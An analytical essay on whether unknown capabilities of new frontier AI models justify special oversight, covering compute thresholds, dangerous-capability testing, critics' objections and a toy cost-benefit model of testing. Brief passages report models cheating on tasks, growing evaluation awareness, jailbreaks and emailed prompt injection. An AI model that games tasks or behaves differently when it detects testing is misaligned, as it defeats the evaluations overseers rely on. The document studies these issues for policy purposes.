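# Do the unknown capabilities of new AI models justify special oversight of the frontier?

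## What is unknown about a new model, and what special oversight means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Models lose this status as companies train stronger ones. Many laws and company rules put frontier models under extra scrutiny, partly because nobody can say in advance what a model more capable than all earlier ones will be able to do. But the abilities of smaller and older models are uncertain too. Does uncertainty about a new frontier model justify rules that don't apply to other models, and if so, how strict can those rules be?

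In late 2026 the frontier consisted mainly of three model families: Claude from Anthropic, GPT from OpenAI and Gemini from Google. That November, Anthropic released its new flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, on the 9th, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Which model leads depends on the measure. Fable 5.2 came first with 65 points on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On Arena, where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Gemini 4 Carbon was first at the end of the month and Fable 5.2 was eighth, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Votes reflect taste as well as ability, so the Intelligence Index is probably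 the better guide here.

### How a model gets abilities that nobody wrote down

Training starts with pretraining. The developer collects a huge body of text and code, splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right token slightly more probable next time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that brought the argument from novelty into policy, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) say that this simple method produces "surprisingly broad capabilities".

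After pretraining, the developer shapes the model with further training. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, says that pretraining creates the abilities and the later work draws them out, though he grants that newer methods can blur this distinction.

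The usual measure of pretraining is the loss, or log-perplexity. For a text of n tokens that the model has not seen in training, it is

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

The loss is the negative of the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. Pachocki gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce new results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rose only from 37% to 40% to 47%, though the models are very different.

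Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers can make this estimate before training begins, which partly explains why several laws use a compute threshold. But compute is only a proxy for ability. Anderljung and colleagues point out that better data and new algorithms can also push a model to the frontier. For a similar reason, one reaction from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, favours loss over compute, because a large part of the recent speed-up seems to come from using compute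 more efficiently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its training compute, size and data. One common form is L = E + A/Pᵃ + B/Dᵇ, where L is the loss, P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that no model can get below because text is partly random. Developers fit the constants on small training runs and use them to forecast the loss of a large one. The formula has no term for abilities such as chemistry or hacking, so a loss forecast does not by itself show which abilities a new model will have. Pachocki reports that strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once OpenAI's losses fell below 0.8, and that nobody could have predicted they would appear at that level. The pace at which loss falls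 also varies over the years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. However, the paper plots loss against release date, so heavier spending or better methods could explain the acceleration without contradicting any scaling law. The data also come from only one company's models, measured on that company's own code.

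No step in training specifies an ability. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer from the European think tank CFG, describes models as "grown, not built". Even experts cannot confidently infer a model's abilities from its parameters, so they have to run the model and observe what it does. Sometimes members of the public discover a behaviour. After ChatGPT's release, two researchers noticed that when they asked it to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", it defined the word "distribute", a harmless response that OpenAI's engineers had not planned.

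### Tests for danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Evaluators pick a harm, such as a non-expert making a biological weapon, and work out which parts of the job a model would have to supply. They turn those parts into gradable tasks, run the model on them, and compare the results with a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the release's safety report, covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to advance AI research. In biology, OpenAI used separate evaluations for its High threshold and its more severe Critical threshold. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical in cybersecurity and at High in the other two fields.

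A model may be able to do things that its maker's safeguards block. TecAdmin notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. An evaluator who tested only Fable might measure the effect of its safeguards and miss what the underlying model can do.

Tests are also better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. CFG gives the example of lying. If a model lies in one test out of a hundred, the tester has strong evidence that it can lie, but a hundred honest answers only cover those hundred situations. A model that lied 3% of the time would pass a hundred independent tests about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even that estimate is valid only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations that matter, and testers can't draw a fair sample from situations nobody has thought of.

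The model's own behaviour can also spoil a test. Before GPT-5's release in 2025, METR had another AI review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR judged that unlikely but found many cases of cheating (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Greater evaluation awareness makes a clean test result less reliable.

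Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. GPT-4 could already reason usefully step by step. Pachocki says this motivated OpenAI to train for the skill directly, which led to today's reasoning models. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, dates the speed-up in capabilities to around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning after pretraining and more computing time per answer. One of its four measures, the WeirdML benchmark, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suspects the reason may be the benchmark's restrictions, which give models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

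Even a menu setting can change a model's score. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its maximum effort setting; one level lower, it ties with its rivals at 62, as Mowshowitz observes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A score therefore describes a model in a particular set-up, and it is better read as a lower bound on what the model can do than as an upper bound. Users can get better results after release by finding better prompts or building better tools, without any change to the parameters. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat their risk assessments for this reason.

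Who can elicit a model's capabilities depends on who holds its parameters. The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it and cut off access. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and anyone with enough hardware can train a copy to stop refusing requests. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a score of 46, although its weights were not yet public. That was 12 points behind the leading model, compared with a gap of 3 on the previous version of the index. The company had just rebuilt the index around private tests, which may explain part of the increase.

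### Untested and unprecedented models

An untested model is one, of any size, whose dangerous capabilities nobody has yet measured. There are a great many. In the last week of November 2026, one French ranking added 103 models to its catalogue, according to HeadTopics' *Classement IA*. Some of them can run on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, and a few, such as Viking, had a provisional score of zero for lack of public measurements. Viking serves as an example here, although the missing measurements concern general ability and somebody may have tested it for danger without publishing the results.

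What is unknown about a model like Viking is limited, because evaluators have already examined far stronger models. Whatever Viking can do in biology or hacking most likely falls within the range they have seen. This isn't certain, because special training can make a small model very capable in one narrow field. Anderljung and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that produced over 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. They exclude such narrow systems from their definition of frontier AI and would cover them with more targeted rules.

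An unprecedented model is one expected to be more capable than every model measured so far. Evaluators can use earlier models to estimate roughly the least it can do, but not the most. OpenAI's coming models are the obvious example. Pachocki expects them to reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 and to bring new "transformative capabilities", but says "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He also says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

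Unprecedented models all start out untested, but they make up a very small share of untested models. A model is unprecedented only until evaluators have measured it properly, and it then becomes the precedent for the next leader. A model can also be unprecedented in one field but not in another. OpenAI called the two GPT-6.2 models its most capable releases for cybersecurity, while by Mowshowitz's reading their results on the High-level biology tests slipped slightly. Because the definition includes the word "expected", someone has to forecast before the tests that a model will surpass the others, relying mainly on training compute and loss.

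New abilities may also turn up where people aren't looking. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged government agencies to strengthen their encryption and counted recent discoveries by frontier AI companies as part of a "significant threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. In a joint statement with two other federal offices, it also said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, took the episode as a warning to anyone who thinks they have a complete list of what AI will do. That seems fair, but we can learn little from it about how often such surprises turn out to be disasters.

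### What special oversight covers

Special oversight means duties that apply to frontier models and not to AI models in general. The measures run from light to heavy, roughly in this order:

| Measure | What the developer has to do | What it costs if the model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying a regulator | Report a training run or a finished model, with basic facts about it | Paperwork, and some risk of leaked plans |
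| Testing before release | Run dangerous-capability evaluations and record the results | Staff, computing time, some delay |
| Outside audit | Give independent evaluators access to the model and to internal information | More delay, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Securing the model | Protect the parameters against theft by outsiders or staff | Expensive security and slower research |
| Limits on release | Withhold the model, or sell it only to approved customers | Lost income, and lost benefits for everyone shut out |
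| Licensing | Get official permission before release, or even before training | All of the above, plus the risk that officials block useful work |

The order is rough, because serious security can burden a developer more than a short audit, and a licence that officials grant on request may burden it less than a ban on public release.

Several of these measures already exist as company practice. METR evaluated GPT-5 as an outside party, and OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has also said it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. OpenAI limits release as well, offering its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers. In testing, that model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS. The same list could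 help defenders fix the flaws or attackers exploit them, so limiting release also keeps a useful tool from some honest people. Anderljung and colleagues are most cautious about licensing. They list licensing the release, and "potentially the development", of frontier models as one option for enforcing safety standards, and they warn in the same passage about overregulation.

A reason strong enough to justify notification, the top row of the table, may be much too weak to justify a licence, the bottom row. Notification is such a small burden that a modest chance of learning something useful can justify it. A licence can stop a harmless model altogether, so its defenders have to show that serious danger is reasonably likely, that a licence would reduce it, and that a less burdensome measure, such as testing or an audit, would not be enough. Not knowing what a model can do may be enough to justify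 notification, and perhaps a test, but it does not show that the model is dangerous.

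## The argument from novelty and the objection to it

Anderljung and colleagues tried to get from "nobody knows what this model can do" to "the law should treat it differently". Their paper doesn't number its steps, but the argument from novelty, the claim that unprecedented models deserve extra oversight because nobody can know their capabilities in advance, comes to roughly this:

1. A new generation of general-purpose models can gain abilities that nobody predicted.
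2. Some of those abilities could cause severe harm, for example by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon.
3. Tests before release can find some dangerous abilities that would otherwise come to light only in use.
4. Once a model is in wide use, its developer can't reliably stop people from misusing or copying it.
5. Models weaker than ones already found harmless are unlikely to have such abilities.
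6. So the law should put extra duties on frontier models, and should do so before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous.

Only Premise 5 singles out the frontier. Without it, the other premises would support testing every model. The paper discusses it briefly, most clearly in an appendix, as one option for a legal definition. Under that option, the rules would apply only to models more capable than those already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may not be able to tell beforehand whether a new model will be more capable than a tested one, because better data or algorithms can make up for less compute.

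### Unexpected capabilities

The paper calls premise 1 the "unexpected capabilities problem". Loss falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular abilities have sometimes improved suddenly. The examples are modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, all of which are harmless. Gaps in testing and improvements after release add to the problem.

Critics dispute whether the jumps are real, attributing them to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a nearly correct answer no credit. The paper replies that all-or-nothing outcomes are often the ones people care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

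The paper also quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. This supports premise 1 well but casts some doubt on premise 3, because a test before release will probably miss an ability that takes a million users to find.

The paper defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The authors chose "could" because many of the duties they propose, such as assessing risks before training, apply before anyone knows what the model can do. In 2023 they also thought that no deployed model had such capabilities yet, so a rule limited to models that had them would have covered no deployed models.

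The choice makes the definition hard to apply. It is meant to cover only models that there is "good reason to believe" could be dangerous, yet the paper also states that there is no rigorous way to tell before training which models these are. The simplest option it proposes is to use training compute as a stand-in, with 10²⁶ FLOP as an example threshold, and it calls for clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous.

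Some authors preferred to define frontier development as development that aims at novel and broad capabilities, for instance by using more training compute than any model already deployed. A regulator could apply this definition without first judging how dangerous a model might be. But novelty would then have to be the whole justification for oversight. The rules would cover every new leading model, however harmless, and the definition would no longer mention the danger they exist to prevent.

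The extra duties need not be permanent. The paper suggests a risk category for models when testers have found no severe danger but much remains uncertain. After perhaps 12 months of monitoring without clear evidence of severe risk, such a model could move into the "no severe risk" category.

### The price of a surprise

Missing a dangerous ability would matter less if developers could fix the mistake later. Anderljung and colleagues give two reasons why they often can't.

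The "deployment safety problem" is that developers can't reliably control what people do with a released model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals. An attacker can also email someone hidden instructions that a model then follows while sorting their inbox. It's even harder for developers to prevent misuse of an ability they don't know the model has.

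The "proliferation problem" is that capabilities spread through open release, theft and imitation. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The next month, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning LLaMA. Training the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. Copies of a model may already be out when its developer learns that it should have kept the model private.

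The paper says that its examples aren't necessarily typical. More importantly, neither problem is unique to the frontier. People can get round the safeguards of a small model or copy it just as easily, and often more easily. Both problems make a surprise more harmful wherever it happens, so they support special treatment of the frontier only if dangerous surprises are more likely there. Fast copying is also a problem for the proposal, because a dangerous ability that spreads within months will soon exist in models that frontier rules don't cover.

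### Small models are uncertain too

The equal-uncertainty objection is that smaller and older models also have unknown capabilities, so uncertainty doesn't single out the frontier. Some of the best evidence for this is in the 2023 paper, which lists elicitation techniques that are just as available to someone working with an older model. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee made the related point that a model with enough computing power at the time of use can perform as if it were ten times bigger (openparliament.ca).

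*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, by the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024), reports that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with about 4.5% of its parameters. These comparisons show that size is a poor guide to ability. But neither Falcon nor BLOOM was the strongest model of its day, so the comparisons don't show that small models reach new abilities first.

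The objection is right that there is uncertainty on both sides of any line, but the two uncertainties are not necessarily equally worrying. Tests of stronger models give a rough upper bound on the capabilities of a small model like Viking, while an unprecedented model has no such bound. Policy should depend on expected harm, the chance of a harm multiplied by its size, which can differ greatly between two equally untested models.

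But the ceiling is reassuring only if the stronger models turned out to be harmless. Anderljung and colleagues could assume so in 2023, but OpenAI has since placed GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical in cybersecurity. A model somewhat weaker than Astra may be well behind the frontier and still be dangerously good at hacking, so premise 5 no longer gives a reason to exempt it. The objection therefore gets stronger as the frontier gets more dangerous. However, the worry about the weaker model is then that it may have a known dangerous ability, not a novel one.

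Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answers the objection by appealing to cost. It addresses "anticipated" risks, which come from capabilities that models don't have today but may soon develop. It proposes that developers test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities, and that regulators impose restrictions only if the tests find any. If a whole generation passes, regulators raise the threshold. The essay argues that testing every new model instead would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no such risk, and that startups would suffer most because only the largest companies could afford to comply. The figure is plausible, since the French ranking added 103 models in one week of November 2026, a pace of over 5,000 a year, although one week may not be typical.

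The essay concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy, that testing everything might find some dangerous models below the threshold, and that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 may weaken the link between training compute and ability. One of its remedies, which it calls "a bit of a fudge", is to cover models whose capabilities are similar to those above the threshold. But somebody would have to test a model, or guess, to know whether its capabilities are similar, which is the original difficulty. The cost argument also works only against a duty to test every model in full. A cheap screening test, or full tests on a sample of small models, would avoid most of the expense.

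Transformer deliberately leaves open whether thresholds should rise over time to follow the frontier or fall as dangerous capabilities reach smaller models. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, written in 2024 by the policy analyst Dean Ball, argues that there is no good answer. If the threshold rises, it covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller firms soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If it stays around 10²⁶ FLOP, cheaper computing will eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight. Thresholds also give companies another reason to economise on compute, which they already want to do because it costs money. The essay's example is a model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters.

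Even so, Hyperdimensional accepts reporting requirements at frontier levels of compute. It also grants that the biggest developers tend to reach new capabilities first. How useful that is as a warning depends on how long their lead lasts and what anyone can do in response.

### If nobody can predict, nobody can draw the line

Hooker's main objection uses premise 1, that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, against the conclusion. If the premise is true, she argues, nobody can know that danger begins at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP either, and no law that uses those figures has justified them. She calls thresholds "precautionary policy". In July 2024 no deployed model exceeded the US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule rested on a belief about future models. Meanwhile, models already in use posed considerable risks, and governments had few technical staff to deal with those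 risks.

Hooker's evidence is the poor record of forecasts about particular abilities. Scaling laws forecast only loss, and they often rest on fewer than 100 models. Regulators need forecasts several orders of magnitude ahead, where such forecasts are least accurate. But she notes that performance on some tasks is easier to forecast, and that code generation improves fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. So a forecast might be good enough for one dangerous ability and useless for another.

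Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) go further, arguing in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that nobody can falsify the claim that new abilities emerge unexpectedly with scale, because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. That is a fair objection to treating the claim as a scientific law. But a regulator can rely on the more modest, testable claim that forecasts developers write down in advance often miss abilities the models turn out to have.

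Hooker's objection is very strong against any particular number but much weaker against giving some models more scrutiny than others, which she accepts. She would concentrate audits on the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index of several risk measures.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that Hooker overlooks what a threshold can and should be for. They want it to be an initial filter. When a model crosses it, the developer notifies the regulator and evaluates the model, and the results help decide what restrictions, if any, should follow. In general, they hold that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties. US environmental assessments similarly start with a simple check of a contaminant's concentration and investigate further only if it exceeds a set level.

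Compute suits this first step because a developer can estimate it before training and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also rises with the developer's budget. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million, and for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP about $7 million.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute does not measure danger. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these links is perfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, for example, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 in the simplest statistical case (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). That may be good enough for deciding which companies should file a report, but it is a bad basis for deciding what to ban. Heim and Koessler also accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous, and that risk depends on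 who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself. They grant that more capable models may fail less often, which would lower one kind of risk, and say nobody yet has the data to tell whether this outweighs the risk that greater capability adds.

One part of their proposal is now outdated. They would count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to it. They knew that improvements after pretraining could match a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but planned to address them at the evaluation stage. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, so a model can become far more capable without any more pretraining compute, and the filter might never select it for evaluation.

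### Regulating use instead

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that the model is the wrong thing to regulate. His essay began as a critical review of a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which said that capabilities are hard to predict and understand, so rules that don't require enough testing before release may fail to prevent severe harm. Howard calls this a non sequitur because, in his view, a model is a mathematical function that can't hurt anybody until someone uses it.

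Howard compares general-purpose models to computers and pens, which can always be misused. He argues that the only way to ensure a model is safe would be to offer the public a restricted service instead of the full model. The few people with full access would then hold enormous power over everyone else. Howard thinks rules requiring this would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI stops improving. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is the situation the rules are meant for, they would create a dangerous imbalance of power.

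Howard would regulate high-risk applications and hold people liable for the harm they do with a model. He would also require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would secure the infrastructure itself. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing all such printers would be a big job, but a smaller and less invasive one than restricting the world's computers.

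He is right that no test can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, but tests are worthwhile if they reveal some dangers early enough for someone to act. Rules on use also work much better on hospitals and banks, which the law can easily find, than on criminals and hostile governments, which is why Anderljung and colleagues want to act earlier. A model does have to run to cause harm, but developers start running it long before release. Thieves can also steal it before then, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that harm can arise even if the developer never offers the model to outsiders.

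Heim and Koessler concede part of Howard's case. They would tackle discrimination in hiring or education mainly through rules on applications, and copyright and privacy through rules on all general-purpose models. They say most AI requirements should not depend on training compute. Howard's argument about power is strongest against licensing and long-term limits on access, since both decide who gets to use the best models. It gives hardly any reason to oppose a notification requirement or a test whose results leave the model on sale.

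### Where the two sides stand now

Heim repeats this position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a law article he co-wrote with Pistillo, Van Arsdale and others, which says that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities not yet seen in existing ones. Others have since built stricter proposals on the same reasoning. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that governments use compute as a proxy because they often learn of capabilities only after training or even deployment. It proposes that only developers who submit to oversight be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more cautious and treats a useful threshold as a pragmatic compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure.

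The clearest shift is in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which shares four authors with the 2023 paper: Anderljung, Brundage, O'Keefe and Trager. It defines a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a model can be frontier without being unprecedented. It also calls for auditors to examine whole companies, including their security and internal use of AI. Brundage and colleagues now argue for oversight less because the systems may surprise us than because they are powerful and outsiders can't check what companies claim about them.

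Dean Ball is also an author, but he probably hasn't changed his mind, because the paper relies on private auditors and he attacked compute thresholds in his 2024 essay. The paper also warns that authors other than Brundage don't necessarily endorse every claim. The same caution applies to Hooker, because the 2023 paper that lists her as a co-author carries a similar warning. Her view of compute has not softened since 2024. In her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she still treats the relationship between training compute and performance as highly uncertain and rapidly changing.

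Other critics have developed the point about small models catching up. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which diminishing returns shrink the advantage of very large models over time, so limits on compute may not stop frontier capabilities from spreading everywhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's criticism and lists ways to get more capability from less training compute, including distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes a position close to Heim and Koessler's. It accepts compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen but denies that they can govern what happens after training.

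So the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. The defenders acknowledge that compute is a crude measure, and several critics would still use it to decide who has to report. But there is no agreement even on what "frontier" means. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, possible danger and compute, alongside the view that frontier AI is just hype.

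### The facts in dispute

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts:

- How often do developers fail to predict a dangerous ability? If their forecasts are usually good, they can prepare for specific dangers and novelty matters less.
- Do dangerous abilities appear first in the most capable general-purpose models? Premise 5 is in trouble if good elicitation or specialised training can get a small model there sooner.
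- How long is the catch-up lag, the time before cheaper or open-weight models can do the same? Testing the frontier gives little warning if the answer is a few weeks.
- How many dangerous abilities do tests before release find, and how many come to light only through wide use?
- When AI has contributed to serious harm, was the cause usually a new ability, or a familiar one in the hands of someone who wanted to misuse it?
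- What would it cost to test smaller models well enough to be useful? Transformer's argument depends on the cost being high.

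## When uncertainty is a reason to test a model

A toy calculation can show which of those facts matter much more than others. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Put every model on a single scale of dangerous capability, and suppose that a model can enable severe harm once it reaches level T. Before any testing, evaluators forecast that a new model will be at level m. They know the forecast may be wrong, and their uncertainty about the true level follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and spread s. Then

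chance of danger = 1 − Φ((T − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With s = 1, the true level falls within one unit of the forecast about two times in three.

### Equal uncertainty, unequal risk

Suppose evaluators expect a frontier model to fall 1.5 units short of T and a small model to fall 4 units short, with a spread of 1 for both. The frontier model then has a 6.7% chance of being dangerous, and the small model has about a 0.003% chance, or 1 in 32,000. Evaluators are equally uncertain about both models, but the frontier model is roughly 2,100 times as likely to be dangerous.

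Novelty alone isn't enough reason to test a model either. A new frontier model 4 units short of T would have the same tiny chance of reaching it as the small model, even if it broke records on ordinary benchmarks. Novelty adds risk only if it widens the spread or if the leading models are already close to T, so anyone who argues from novelty needs some evidence about where danger begins.

The figure of 0.003% is also less reliable than it looks, because it assumes a bell curve, whose thin tails make an error of four spreads nearly impossible. Forecasters of new technology make large errors more often than that. Under a curve with fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the frontier model's chance is 11.5% and the small model's is 1.4%, which makes the frontier model only about eight times as risky.

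### Where the objection wins

Suppose small models are harder to forecast, perhaps because users can fine-tune them for one narrow task, and have a spread of 2. The small model's chance of danger then rises to 2.3%, about a third of the frontier model's. But there are many more small models, and a thousand like this one would include about 23 dangerous ones on average. A rule that covered only the frontier would miss them.

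The average of 23 holds whether or not the models are independent, but the range of likely outcomes depends on it. If they are independent, meaning that evaluators who find one small model surprisingly capable learn nothing about the others, the number of dangerous models would almost always be between 13 and 32. But real small models often share a base model, training data or methods, so a trick that works on one may work on many. In the extreme case where one surprise affects all of them equally, there is a 97.7% chance that none is dangerous and a 2.3% chance that all thousand are.

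If small models have the same unexpected capabilities, evaluators can test a handful and learn about the rest. Otherwise, they have to test nearly all of them to find the 23 dangerous ones. Even then, those 23 probably wouldn't cause 23 times as much harm as one, because the same attackers could use any of them.

### What a test is worth

Economists call the benefit of learning something before a decision the value of information. A test has this value only if the result could change what somebody does. If a company will release its model whatever the result, or a regulator will block it whatever the result, the test is useless for that decision. A simple rule is to test when

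chance of danger × harm × share of harm averted > cost of the test

Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm if nobody noticed the danger, and a test that costs $2 million would avert 30% of that harm on average. For example, the test might catch 60% of dangerous models, and the safeguards that follow might prevent half the harm from each one caught.

| Model | Units below T | Spread | Chance of danger | Expected harm averted | Worth testing? |
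|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 1.5 | 1 | 6.7% | About $200 million | Yes |
| Small | 4 | 1 | 0.003% | About $95,000 | No |
| Small, harder to forecast | 4 | 2 | 2.3% | About $68 million | Yes |

With these figures, a test is worth running once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.067%, or 1 in 1,500. The frontier model's estimated chance of 6.7% is about a hundred times that threshold, so testing it would be justified even if the estimate were far too high. Testing the small model becomes worthwhile when its spread reaches about 1.25, so two people who disagree only a little about how predictable small models are can reach opposite conclusions about testing them.

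The size of the harm matters as much as its chance. If the harm were $210 billion instead of $10 billion, the small model would be worth a $2 million test even with a spread of 1. This is a problem for anyone who defends frontier-only rules by pointing to enormous catastrophes, because a large enough catastrophe justifies testing almost every model. A regulator who can pay for only a few tests still averts about 2,100 times as much expected harm per dollar by starting with the frontier model. Even with a harm of $10 billion, a screening test that works as well as the $2 million test is worth running on the small model too if it costs less than $95,000.

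The cost so far includes only the test itself, but delaying release also deprives users of the model's benefits. Suppose those benefits are worth $100 million a month. A test that delays release by one month then costs $102 million in all, which is still worth paying. A two-month delay raises the total to $202 million and cancels the gain. Banning the model would avert the whole expected harm of about $670 million, but the lost benefits would exceed that within seven months. So the 6.7% chance may not justify a ban, even though it easily justifies a quick test.

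False alarms are another drawback of testing, and they are a much bigger problem for small models. If a test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and catches 60% of dangerous ones, a little under half of the frontier models it flags are dangerous. Among small models with a spread of 1, only about 1 in 2,600 flagged models is dangerous. A regulator who restricted every flagged small model would almost always be restricting a harmless one.

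### Learning about weaker models from stronger ones

Testing the frontier model can also change the estimate for a small one. If capabilities rise together, any surprise large enough to make the small model dangerous would have made the frontier model dangerous too. So if a perfectly reliable test found the frontier model harmless, the small model must also be harmless. This is the reason for exempting models weaker than ones already found harmless.

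The logic depends on how closely the forecasting errors for the two models are correlated. The small model, with a spread of 2, starts with a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. After a clean test of the frontier model, that chance falls to zero if the correlation is 1, to about 0.26% if it is 0.9, and to 1.6% if it is 0.5. With no correlation, it stays at 2.3%. Even at a correlation of 0.9, testing the small model separately would avert about $8 million of expected harm, four times the cost of the test.

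Testing errors weaken the inference further. If the frontier test misses 40% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the small model's chance of being dangerous only to about 1%, even with perfect correlation.

A clean test of a stronger model is poor evidence that a smaller one is safe when special training has given the smaller model a skill that the stronger one lacks. The inference also requires the tested model to be stronger, which its size doesn't guarantee. Hooker compared two years of submissions to a public leaderboard and found a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters that scored below the best model under that size. A clean test of one of those larger models would be poor evidence that the best smaller model is safe.

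If testing shows that the frontier model is dangerous, the chance that the small model is also dangerous rises from 2.3% to about 12% with a correlation of 0.5, and to about 30% with a correlation of 0.9. Models just behind the frontier then deserve a closer look, as they now do in cybersecurity.

### Deciding without probabilities

All of this assumes that someone can estimate the chance of danger. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that certain AI technologies pose deep uncertainties instead of risks, because nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of the bad outcomes. The break-even point partly resolves this problem, since evaluators only need to judge whether the chance is above or below 1 in 1,500, but they can't do that if they have no idea what the chance is.

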